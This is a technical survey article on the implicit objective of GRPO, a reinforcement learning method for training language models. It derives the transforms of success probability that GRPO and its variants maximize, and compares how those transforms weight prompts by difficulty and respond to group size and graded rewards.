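# What GRPO Optimizes: Theories of Its Implicit Objective

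## What does GRPO compute, and why does its objective have to be derived?

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training large language models. The model produces answers, a scoring rule rewards them, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO differs from other such algorithms in judging each answer relative to a group of answers the model produces for the same prompt. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. They applied it to a much larger model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One version, R1-Zero, skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions and improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. *Reasoning Curriculum*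 (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to that success and to the algorithm's efficiency.

GRPO is more efficient than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, because it doesn't need a second network. PPO uses that network, which is typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer is likely to score. An answer then earns credit for scoring above the estimate. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the estimate instead.

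GRPO maximizes a short, published formula, but the formula depends on the model that produced the latest samples, so it changes at every training step. It therefore doesn't directly show where many steps together take the model, which several theorists have tried to derive since 2025.

### Policies, groups and rewards

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model's distribution over answers is called a policy, and π(o|q) is the probability that the model answers prompt q with o.

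GRPO involves three policies. The current policy π is the one being trained. The old policy π_old is the copy of the model that generated the current samples. The reference policy π_ref, usually the starting model, is used in a penalty that discourages π from drifting away from it. π_ref is usually described as fixed, but it may change during training. When training R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced it with the latest model every 400 steps.

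Rewards can come from a learned model, as in *DeepSeekMath*, or from an automatic check. A reward from an automatic check is called verifiable and equals 1 or 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) distinguishes three kinds: matching a final answer against a known solution, running generated code against tests, and checking a constraint such as the required format. R1-Zero's reward added a format score to the accuracy score with equal weight, but most of the theory assumes a single right-or-wrong reward.

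Under such a reward a policy has, for each prompt, a success probability p, the total probability that it gives to correct answers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For independent samples on one prompt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

A model with p = 0.05 succeeds 5% of the time with one sample and 64% of the time with twenty. A benchmark averages pass@k over its prompts, so the ranking of two models can depend on k. Suppose that model A always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while model B solves each with probability 0.3 per sample. At k = 1, A scores 50% and B scores 30%. At k = 10, A still scores 50%, but B scores 97%.

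### The formula, term by term

For each prompt GRPO samples G answers o₁, …, o_G from π_old, collects their rewards r₁, …, r_G, and adjusts π so as to increase

$$J(\pi;\pi_{\text{old}})=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_i\Big)\right],$$

where the expectation runs over prompts and over groups drawn from π_old, and

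$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi(o_i|q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i|q)},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{s},\qquad D_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i|q)}{\pi(o_i|q)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_i|q)}{\pi(o_i|q)}-1 .$$

Here m is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation. This is the version of the formula in *DeepSeek-R1*, with a second argument added to J to show that it depends on π_old.

The probability ratio ρ_i is the current policy's probability of an answer divided by the old policy's. It equals 1 at the start of each round, and clipping limits how far one batch can push it. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of an answer with a positive advantage stops increasing the objective once the answer is 1.2 times as likely as before. Lowering the probability of an answer with a negative advantage stops increasing the objective once that probability has fallen to 0.8 times its old value. *DeepSeekMath*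 made only one update per batch, so the ratio was still 1 and clipping had no effect. R1-Zero's training made 16 successive updates from each batch of 8,192 answers, during which π could move away from π_old.

The advantage A_i carries the comparison within the group. Take four answers of which only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 1/4. The squared deviations are 9/16, 1/16, 1/16 and 1/16, which average to a variance of 3/16 and a standard deviation of √3/4, or about 0.433. The correct answer therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The four numbers add up to zero, as the advantages of any group must. The same arithmetic for the other possible groups of four gives:

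| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none present |

The advantage of a correct answer therefore depends on the other answers in its group. In the top and bottom rows the formula gives 0/0, so those rows need a convention. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) sets the advantage to zero in that case. Many implementations get the same result by adding a small constant to the denominator, here called the stabilizer c. A group with uniform rewards then contributes nothing to the reward term, and the training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* filters such groups out.

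The last term, D_i, is the penalty, which is never negative. It is 0 when π and π_ref give the sampled answer the same probability, about 0.31 when π_ref gives it twice the probability that π does, and about 0.19 when π_ref gives it half. Its weight β was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1-Zero. Some later recipes, including those of *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum*, omit the penalty (β = 0) to encourage exploration.

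### The RLHF objective and the two KL divergences

The natural point of comparison is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established way of fitting language models to human preferences. It uses a reward model trained on people's choices between answers, and it maximizes

$$J_{\text{RLHF}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q,\;o\sim\pi}\big[r(o|q)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

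that is, expected reward minus β times a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The measure is not symmetric:

$$\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(o|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o|q)}\right],\qquad \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o|q)}{\pi(o|q)}\right].$$

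The divergence on the left, which RLHF uses, is the reverse KL, and the one on the right is the forward KL. Vojnovic and Yun call the left one "direct" and the right one "reverse", so their "reverse" is what most of the literature on language models calls "forward".

The direction of the KL divergence matters most when π gives zero probability to an answer that π_ref sometimes produces. Suppose π_ref gives two answers equal probability. If π gives them 90% and 10%, the reverse KL is 0.37 and the forward KL is 0.51. If π gives them 100% and 0%, the reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while the forward KL becomes infinite. DeepSeek's researchers chose D_i as an estimator of the reverse KL, but Vojnovic and Yun show that it has essentially the same effect on training as the forward KL.

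### Why one cannot read the aim off the formula

The RLHF objective is a function of π alone. Given two policies, one can evaluate it on both and see which is better, and this stays true however the optimizer happens to get from one to the other. GRPO's J has two arguments. In each round GRPO samples from π_old, converts the rewards into advantages, and from then on treats those advantages as constants. The gradient sees π only in the probability ratio and in the penalty. Where the round begins, with π = π_old, the reward part of the gradient is

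$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(o_i|q)\right],$$

an instruction to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. After one or more updates the new model generates new groups, GRPO computes new advantages, and J has become another function.

Setting the two arguments equal and studying J(π; π) does not solve this problem. With all ratios at 1, the reward part is the average of the advantages in a group, which is always zero, however good or bad the model is. The penalty part averages to the reverse KL, provided π gives some probability to every answer that π_ref can produce. This leaves −β KL(π‖π_ref), which is maximized at π = π_ref. If this were the objective, training should leave the model exactly where it started. The value of GRPO's objective during a run also doesn't measure progress, because its reward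 part returns to zero whenever a new round begins.

The function J changes with the old policy. Suppose rewards are right-or-wrong, groups are very large, and there is no clipping or penalty. If the old policy succeeds on a prompt with probability 0.5, the reward term for a new policy with success probability p is (p − 0.5)/0.5, which has slope 2. If the old policy succeeds with probability 0.9, the term is (p − 0.9)/0.3, which has slope 3.33. Both terms rise with p, so for a single prompt the change is largely consistent with the obvious reading that GRPO makes correct answers more likely. However, a model trains on thousands of prompts with one set of parameters, and a change that helps on one prompt may hurt on another. In this example, a small gain on the 0.9 prompt outweighs an equal loss on the 0.5 prompt, and the relative weight of the two prompts changes as the model improves on either.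 To say what GRPO optimizes, we therefore have to find something that stays fixed as J changes.

### Two meanings of "implicit objective"

The literature offers two candidates, and they answer different questions.

One is a fixed function of the model whose gradient equals the expected GRPO update. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, look for it in the form

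$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[F(p(q))\big],$$

the average over prompts of some increasing transform F of the success probability. If such an F exists, GRPO without its penalty is ordinary stochastic gradient ascent on this average, and the shape of F determines how training trades one prompt against another. Existence is not automatic, because a rule that assigns a direction to every setting of the parameters need not be the gradient of anything. For right-or-wrong rewards F does exist, and for large groups it comes close to the arcsine of √p.

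The other candidate is the policy at which updating stops. Vojnovic and Yun define a stationary policy as one that maximizes J when the samples come from that same policy, so another round need not change it. Mroueh finds a stopping point by iteration, maximizing the objective in each round, using the result as the next old policy, and tracking the success probability. A map T gives each round's success probability from the previous one, pₙ = T(pₙ₋₁), and a fixed point p* satisfies p* = T(p*).

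We cannot tell from F alone where training with a penalty ends, or learn much from the stationary policy about how training gets there. Davis and Recht point out that without a penalty, the choice of F does not change the best attainable result if the model is flexible enough, because every increasing F is largest when all probability is on correct answers. F then affects only the path of training and the compromises a model makes when it cannot get everything right. With a penalty (β > 0), the stationary policy depends on β, π_ref and the exact form of the penalty.

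### The usual idealizations

Both kinds of derivation simplify the algorithm, though not every author makes every simplification.

- No clipping. Vojnovic and Yun and Mroueh both drop it. The former argue that sufficiently small steps keep the probability ratio inside the clipping range anyway.
- Whole answers as single actions. The original formula in *DeepSeekMath* has a separate ratio and a separate penalty for every token, and it divides each answer's sum by the answer's length. The theory uses one ratio and one penalty per answer.
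- A policy free to take any distribution. The analyses of resting points maximize over all probability distributions instead of over the parameters of a network, which makes each prompt a problem of its own. Davis and Recht do not need this for their gradient result.
- Exact averages. Mroueh computes advantages from the old policy's true success probability, as if the group were infinitely large. The other two analyses also treat finite groups.
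- An exact penalty. Mroueh puts the reverse KL itself where GRPO has the estimator D_i, while Vojnovic and Yun keep D_i.

The papers also use different notation. Two of them use h for different functions, and ε often denotes both the clipping range and the stabilizer. Mroueh adds the stabilizer to the variance, under the square root, while Davis and Recht add it to the standard deviation. The table gives one notation with its equivalents.

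| Symbol | Meaning | Other notation |
|---|---|---|
| π, π_old, π_ref | current, old and reference policy | |
| G | number of answers sampled per prompt | M in Davis and Recht |
| A_i | advantage of answer i | Z_i in Davis and Recht |
| β | weight of the penalty | |
| ε | clipping range | |
| c | stabilizer in the advantage's denominator | ε in Davis and Recht and Mroueh; δ in *AgentMath* |
| p, p_ref, p* | success probability of a policy, of the reference policy, and at a fixed point | |
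| F | transform of the success probability | h in Davis and Recht |
| T | iteration map from one round's success probability to the next | h in Mroueh |
| KL(π‖π_ref) | reverse KL | "direct" KL in Vojnovic and Yun |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | forward KL | "reverse" KL in Vojnovic and Yun |

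## What does the reward term maximize when answers are simply right or wrong?

Without the KL penalty, only the reward term moves the model. If the trainer also makes only one update per batch, GRPO's expected update is the average of A_i ∇log π(o_i|q) over prompts and groups. Davis and Recht proved that under right-or-wrong rewards this update is the exact gradient of a fixed function, the average of F(p) over prompts. The transform F depends on the group size and on how the algorithm turns rewards into advantages, but not on the model or the prompt.

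### Why the update is a gradient

The proof covers any algorithm that weights an answer based only on whether it is correct and on the number s of correct answers among the other G − 1 in its group. A correct answer gets weight b_s and a wrong one gets a_s. GRPO qualifies because, when rewards are 0 or 1, their mean and standard deviation within a group depend only on how many answers are correct.

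Take one answer and hold s fixed. The answer is an independent draw from π, so its expected contribution to the update is

$$\sum_o \pi(o|q)\,w_s(o)\,\nabla\log\pi(o|q)=\sum_o w_s(o)\,\nabla\pi(o|q),$$

where w_s(o) is b_s if o is correct and a_s if it is wrong. The two sides are equal because ∇log π is ∇π divided by π. Now treat the weight as a_s for every answer plus an extra b_s − a_s for the correct ones. The first part adds up to zero, since the probabilities of all answers always sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. The second part is (b_s − a_s)∇p.

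The other answers are independent draws too, so s follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over it gives an expected update of F′(p)∇p, with

$$F'(p)=\sum_{s=0}^{G-1}(b_s-a_s)\binom{G-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}.$$

By the chain rule F′(p)∇p is the gradient of F(p), which completes the proof. The result holds for an ordinary network with shared parameters.

The gap b_s − a_s is the change in an answer's weight when that answer turns from wrong to right and the rest of the group stays the same. For example, in the groups of four given earlier, if the other three answers are all wrong, a correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and a wrong one gets 0, so the gap is 1.73. If one of the other three is correct, the two weights are 1.00 and −0.58, so the gap is 1.58. F′(p) is an average of such gaps, and it measures how much the objective increases for a small rise in p.

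### The transforms of some common weightings

REINFORCE, the classical policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, uses the reward itself as the weight. The gap is always 1, so F(p) = p and the algorithm maximizes average accuracy. Many trainers use RLOO, a variant that subtracts the average reward of the other answers. This lowers b_s and a_s by the same amount, which reduces noise without changing F. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its gap is 1 − 1/G for every s, so it too maximizes p, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) also finds.

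Rejection sampling throws away the wrong answers and averages ∇log π over the correct ones, skipping the prompt if there are none. A correct answer with s correct companions gets weight G/(s+1), and the sum works out to

$$F'(p)=\frac{1-(1-p)^G}{p}.$$

When the group is large enough that it probably contains a correct answer, this is close to 1/p, the slope of log p. Davis and Recht also describe a way to get exactly log p, by sampling until a fixed number of correct answers has turned up and then averaging over those. On a prompt with p = 0.01, that takes about 100 samples for each correct answer.

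In a very large GRPO group, the mean reward is close to p and the standard deviation is close to √(p(1−p)). The gap between a correct and a wrong answer is then 1/√(p(1−p)), which integrates to

$$F(p)=2\arcsin\sqrt p .$$

This function rises from 0 at p = 0 to π at p = 1. Its slope is 2 at p = 0.5 and 3.33 at p = 0.9, the same as the slopes of GRPO's written objective for old policies with those success probabilities. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation changes the slope to 1/(p(1−p)) and F to the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)).

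| F(p) | F′(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 | 10.1 |
| log p | 1/p | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| log-odds | 1/(p(1−p)) | 101 | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 | 101 |

The literature describes GRPO's weighting in two ways that seem to conflict. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* finds extra weight on the easiest and hardest prompts, as in the table. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe GRPO as concentrating on prompts of intermediate difficulty. Both descriptions are right, because they measure different quantities. The slope F′(p) multiplies ∇p, and ∇p itself shrinks at the extremes. A lemma in Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), *Advantage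 Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, gives the size of the effect:

$$\nabla p=p(1-p)\big(\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi\mid\text{correct}]-\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi\mid\text{wrong}]\big).$$

The overall multiplier on the difference in brackets is therefore p(1−p)F′(p). For GRPO this equals √(p(1−p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.1 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. For plain accuracy, F(p) = p, it is 0.25 and about 0.01 at the same points. GRPO thus shifts weight toward both extremes compared with plain accuracy, but prompts that the model solves half the time still get the most weight. For F(p) = log p the multiplier is 1 − p, so the hardest prompts get the most weight, and for the log-odds it is 1 everywhere.

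### Groups of realistic size

The slope of the arcsine transform is infinite at p = 0, which no finite group can reproduce. With G answers F′(p) is an average of G gaps, so it can't exceed the largest of them. For GRPO without a stabilizer the gaps are

$$b_s-a_s=\sqrt{\frac{G-s-1}{s+1}}+\sqrt{\frac{s}{G-s}} .$$

At G = 2 both gaps equal 1, so F(p) = p exactly. At G = 3 all three gaps equal √2, and F is again a straight line. This happens because every mixed group of two has a standard deviation of 1/2, and every mixed group of three has one of about 0.47. Dividing by a constant only rescales the update, much like changing the learning rate. F first curves at G = 4, but only slightly, with its slope falling from 1.73 at the ends to 1.62 in the middle. With graded rewards, a pair does lose information, since, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out,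 normalization keeps only the sign of the difference.

As p approaches 0, the other answers in the group are almost certainly all wrong, so only the gap for s = 0 matters. The slope therefore approaches that gap, √(G−1), which is about 2.6 for groups of 8, 3.9 for groups of 16 and 7.9 for groups of 64. The formula is symmetric, so the slope has the same limit as p approaches 1.

| Group size | Slope as p → 0 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
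|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.69 | 1.62 |
| 8 | 2.65 | 2.61 | 2.33 | 1.86 |
| 16 | 3.87 | 3.73 | 2.85 | 1.93 |
| very large | infinite | 10.05 | 3.33 | 2.00 |

With 16 answers per prompt, a small gain at p = 0.01 counts about 1.9 times as much as the same gain at p = 0.5, whereas the arcsine formula gives a ratio of 5. The formula is fairly accurate when a group usually contains several correct and several wrong answers, but inaccurate for prompts that the model almost never solves. Increasing G therefore changes what GRPO maximizes as well as reducing the noise in its updates. Rejection sampling depends even more strongly on group size, since the slope of its objective at p = 0 is G.

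Increasing the stabilizer c flattens F further, and Davis and Recht's plots show F approaching a straight line. When c is large compared with the standard deviation, the denominator hardly varies from prompt to prompt.

### When the choice of F matters

Davis and Recht doubt that any of this should decide which algorithm to use, since a sufficiently flexible model has the same best policy under every increasing F. They compare the debate to the one between logistic regression and support vector machines, which use different loss functions but give comparable results when data are plentiful. They see no reason to prefer any F to p itself, but accept that the best choice may vary with the task.

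The argument depends on one model being able to solve every prompt. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) studies a case where it can't. In this case, a policy is a mixture of strategies shared by all prompts, and training shifts weight among the strategies. The paper proves that once strategies specialize, every update that raises average accuracy lowers the probability of success on at least one prompt.

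A version of this model with two prompts and two strategies shows the role of F. Let w be the probability of using the first strategy. Suppose each strategy solves its own prompt 60% of the time and never solves the other. The success probabilities are then 0.6w and 0.6(1−w), which sum to 0.6 for any w. If instead each strategy always solves its own prompt and solves the other 40% of the time, the sum is 1.4 for any w. In both cases average accuracy does not depend on w, so only F distinguishes an even split between the strategies from specializing in one.

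| Sum of F over the two prompts | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.6 and 0 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 arcsin √p | 2.32 | 1.77 | 3.96 | 4.51 |
| log p | −2.41 | −∞ | −0.71 | −0.92 |

The arcsine objective is highest at the even split when the model is weak, and at the specialized split when it is strong. This is because the slope of the arcsine transform falls until p = 0.5 and then rises. Below one half, each further gain on a prompt adds less than the last, so evening out the two probabilities raises the total. Above one half, each further gain adds more, so perfecting one prompt while the other gets worse raises the total. If the two probabilities must sum to exactly 1, the arcsine total is π for every split. The slope of log p falls all the way to p = 1, so the total of log p is always highest at the even split, while F(p) = p gives the same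 total for every split.

These differences affect gradient ascent from the first step. Suppose the two prompts have success probabilities of 0.75 and 0.65. The arcsine slopes are 2.31 and 2.10, so the update raises the higher probability and lowers the other, and the gap widens. Under log p the slopes are 1.33 and 1.54, and the gap closes. With 16 answers per group, GRPO's slope is also lowest at p = 0.5, so it widens the gap too, though less strongly. With two or three answers, its slope is constant, like that of plain accuracy, so the update favors neither prompt.

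The even split can also be much better for a user who samples repeatedly. Success rates of 0.3 and 0.3 on two questions give the same average pass@1 as 0.6 and 0, but nearly twice the average pass@10.

The two-prompt example is an extreme case because it has only a single parameter w, while real networks can respond differently to different prompts. But practical training stops after a limited number of steps, usually with many prompts unsolved, and until then F affects which prompts improve first.

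### Reading an altered advantage as an altered objective

Engineers often modify GRPO's advantages by hand, for instance to give hard problems more weight. Thrampoulidis and colleagues, who derived the arcsine result independently of Davis and Recht, show how to translate such a modification into a change of F, and how to go the other way. Write p̂ for the fraction of correct answers in a group. To climb a chosen F, the trainer gives each answer the advantage

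$$A_i=F'(\hat p)\,(r_i-\hat p).$$

In existing GRPO code this amounts to multiplying the usual advantage by F′(p̂)√(p̂(1−p̂)), a one-line change. The match with F is exact only for large groups, because p̂ is a noisy estimate of p. Davis and Recht give a related method for finite groups, which sets the gap b_s − a_s equal to F′(s/(G−1)). For a smooth F, the resulting transform converges to F, up to a constant, as G grows.

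One common modification multiplies GRPO's advantages by 1 − p̂, which weakens the update on prompts that the model already solves. Thrampoulidis and colleagues find that this has much the same effect as the prioritized sampling in Kimi 1.5, a reasoning model whose developers drew prompts more often the more the model failed on them. The large-group objective becomes

$$F(p)=\arcsin\sqrt p+\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

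with slope √((1−p)/p). This slope falls all the way to zero at p = 1, so the modification removes GRPO's preference for specialization. In the two-prompt example with a sum of 1.4, the even split now scores 2.90 and the specialized one 2.75.

The second term in that formula is the standard deviation of the reward, which is largest at p = 0.5. Thrampoulidis and colleagues interpret it as a regularizer, a term that discourages the model from fitting its training problems too closely. They also show that adapting GRPO to maximize pass@2 gives the same formula, in which case no part of it is an added penalty. The mathematics doesn't determine which interpretation is better.

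More generally, multiplying the advantages by (1 − p̂)^(K−1) targets pass@K. The same paper tests this on a model with half a billion parameters, trained to compute expressions of the form a×b + c×d with eight answers per prompt. Higher values of K raised the success rate over many samples but lowered it over few, with diminishing gains as K grew. The task is simple, but the result matches the trade-off that the slopes predict, since a larger K moves weight away from prompts the model is already likely to answer correctly.

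A designer can even choose an F that doesn't always increase with p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues consider adding λ times the entropy of the reward, −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p), to 2 arcsin √p. For λ up to about 1.5, the maximum stays at p = 1. At λ = 2, the sum peaks at 3.22 near p = 0.77 and falls to 3.14 at p = 1, so even a perfectly flexible model would maximize it by answering wrong about a quarter of the time. Davis and Recht's claim that the choice of F doesn't matter covers only increasing transforms.

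### Arguments for a particular F

The most developed case for one transform is the case for log p. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, start from supervised learning, where the standard practice is to maximize the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. A model that reasons before answering also assigns a probability to the correct final answer, namely p, so on their view log p is the natural objective. Trainers use expected reward instead because they can't compute p directly. The two objectives are connected by the expansion

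$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},\qquad \nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k .$$

Expected reward keeps only the first term of the series for log p. Averaging over the correct answers in a group of G keeps the first G terms, which gives the same transform Davis and Recht found for rejection sampling. In practice, this method, which Tajwar and colleagues call MaxRL, uses the advantage (r_i − p̂)/p̂ and skips groups with no correct answer, which reduces the number of terms to G − 1. It differs from GRPO only by dividing by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to graded rewards, and its objective becomes log p when answers are simply right or wrong.

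Davis and Recht had already questioned the appeal to likelihood, because when a prompt has several correct answers, log p is not the log-likelihood of any one label. They know of no rigorous justification for the logarithm in that case. Tajwar and colleagues avoid this problem in mathematics by treating the reasoning as a hidden step and only the final result as the answer, so many correct derivations lead to one label. The objection is stronger for programming, where many different programs pass the same tests.

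The experimental evidence for MaxRL is strongest when the model gets many attempts at each problem. Tajwar and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics prompts with 16 answers per prompt. Across four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO with a single attempt (pass@1). With many attempts (pass@k at large k), it beat both GRPO and the base model in seven of eight comparisons. When a perfect checker picked out the correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to match its results.

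Their measurements are also relevant to the two-prompt example. Over training, GRPO drove the success probabilities of individual prompts toward 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them spread out, as one would expect from the curvature of the two transforms. But RLOO, for which F(p) = p, also drove the probabilities toward 0 or 1, so the rising slope of the arcsine can't be the whole explanation.

Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, argues that there is no general reason to prefer log p as the objective. He places it in a family of objectives F with slope p^(−γ), where γ = 0 gives plain accuracy and γ = 1 gives log p. With large groups, GRPO's slope behaves like γ = 1/2 when p is small. Because a steeper F makes larger updates at the same learning rate, Zheng compares the objectives at equal update length. His measure of immediate gain then depends on the target metric and on how easily training changes each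 prompt's success probability. For pass@1 and a single short step, this measure is highest at γ = 0, because following a metric's own gradient raises that metric fastest. An argument for a steeper F must therefore rely on other metrics or on what happens over many steps.

Noise is another drawback of the log p method. When one answer in 16 is correct, plain reinforcement learning scales that answer's gradient by 1/16, whereas the log p method uses it at full strength. The log p method therefore gives the most weight to the prompts about which the sample contains the least information. Zheng bases this argument on analysis and a stylized example, not on training runs.

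Heckel and colleagues look for the slope F′ that takes the success probability p on one prompt from a given start to a given target in the least time. In their idealized model, which builds on Mroueh's analysis, p rises at a rate proportional to p(1−p)F′(p). Scaling up F′ would always shorten the time, so they fix the total area under F′ between start and target. The optimal slope is then proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)), which is GRPO's large-group weighting.

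The advantage is small, however. This weighting takes about 2% less time than F(p) = p to go from p = 0.1 to p = 0.9, and about 17% less to go from 0.01 to 0.99. The result also depends on which quantity the budget limits. If the budget fixes the area under p(1−p)F′(p) instead, the same calculation gives the log-odds as the best F. Heckel and colleagues mention that alternative and note that the best weighting remains symmetric between easy and hard prompts.

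The symmetry disappears if time is measured in samples instead of updates. When p is small, it takes roughly 1/p samples to find a correct answer. Measuring time this way changes the optimal slope to 1/(p√(1−p)), which on hard prompts is close to 1/p, the slope of log p.

To test this, Heckel and colleagues compared GRPO with several other weightings, including Linear-R, which uses the same advantage as MaxRL except in groups with no correct answer. On arithmetic puzzles, starting from a base model with 2.5% accuracy, Linear-R reached about 80%, while GRPO and RLOO reached about 74%. A log-odds rule, which also gives hard prompts a steep slope, did no better than GRPO. When training began from models that already solved 30% to 40% of the problems, all the weightings performed about equally.

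Part of the gain in the first experiment may not come from F. When every answer in a group is wrong, the successful rules also make all of those answers less likely. Removing that feature from one rule hurt its performance, although the slope of F at p = 0 fell only from 8.5 to 8. Researchers disagree about whether GRPO's uneven weighting harms training. The developers of Dr. GRPO regard it as a bias and remove the division that causes it. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove that the division can speed up convergence, but they find no statistically clear difference between normalization schemes in models with 7 billion parameters.

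## What does the reward term favour when rewards are graded or noisy?

Under right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's reward term always favours correct answers, and F only determines how one prompt trades off against another. Many rewards are instead graded or noisy. A learned reward model might grade three answers to the same prompt 0, 1 and 10. When rewards are noisy, the same answer can earn different amounts on different occasions, as when a forecast's score depends on how an uncertain event turns out. With graded or noisy rewards, the group size can determine which answer the reward term favours.

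### The expected advantage of an answer

Vojnovic and Yun rewrite the reward term so that it assigns a value to each answer. Without clipping, the term averages ρ_i A_i over groups drawn from π_old. Multiplying an answer's probability under π_old by the ratio ρ_i gives its probability under π. The term therefore has the same value as if one answer came from π and the other G − 1 from π_old:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\big[\mathcal P_G(o\,|\,\pi_{\text{old}})\big],\qquad \mathcal P_G(o\,|\,\pi_{\text{old}})=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r_1-m}{s}\;\Big|\;o_1=o,\;o_2,\dots,o_G\sim\pi_{\text{old}}\right].$$

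They call this form of the term the reward preference model. 𝒫_G(o|π_old) is the expected advantage of answer o in a group with G − 1 other answers from the old policy, averaged over any noise in the rewards. Within a round, the reward term shifts probability toward answers with a high 𝒫_G.

### Groups of two count wins and losses

In a group of two, the mean lies halfway between the rewards. The first answer's distance from it is (r₁ − r₂)/2, and the standard deviation is |r₁ − r₂|/2. Dividing one by the other leaves only the sign of r₁ − r₂, so the better answer gets 1, the worse one gets −1, and a tie gives both 0. The expected advantage is therefore

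$$\mathcal P_2(o\,|\,\pi_{\text{old}})=\Pr(o\text{ wins})-\Pr(o\text{ loses}),$$

where the opponent is a random answer from the old policy. A win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 100.

Vojnovic and Yun point out that this matches the reward part of the method that Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed as an alternative to RLHF in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Instead of a reward model that scores single answers, the method uses a preference model that estimates the probability that a random person prefers one answer to another. Training looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which two policies compete for the preference. GRPO's reward term for groups of two also increases with the win probability, since it equals 2 Pr(π beats π_old) − 1 when there are no ties.

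The two methods can differ from reward maximization when preferences form a cycle. Munos and colleagues describe three answers that each beat one of the others two times out of three, because groups of people have different tastes. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, a reward model gives one answer a slightly higher score, and maximizing that score puts all the probability on that answer. The Nash equilibrium keeps the probability of each answer near one third.

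Noisy rewards, unlike fixed ones, can make answers beat each other in a cycle. Suppose answer X earns 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, Y earns 1, 6 or 8, and Z earns 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5, yet X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability 5/9. If every GRPO round with groups of two fully maximized the reward term, a policy that always answered Y would switch to X, then to Z, and then back to Y. GRPO's only opponent is the latest old policy, whereas a Nash equilibrium policy must not lose more often than it wins against any opponent. Munos and colleagues' main algorithm uses a mixture of the current and initial policies as the opponent, and they prove that it converges to the equilibrium of a version of the game with a KL penalty.

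### Large groups keep the relative sizes of rewards

As G grows, the group's mean and standard deviation approach those of the old policy's rewards, μ_old and σ_old. If r(o) is the average reward of answer o, then

$$\mathcal P_\infty(o\,|\,\pi_{\text{old}})=\frac{r(o)-\mu_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}} .$$

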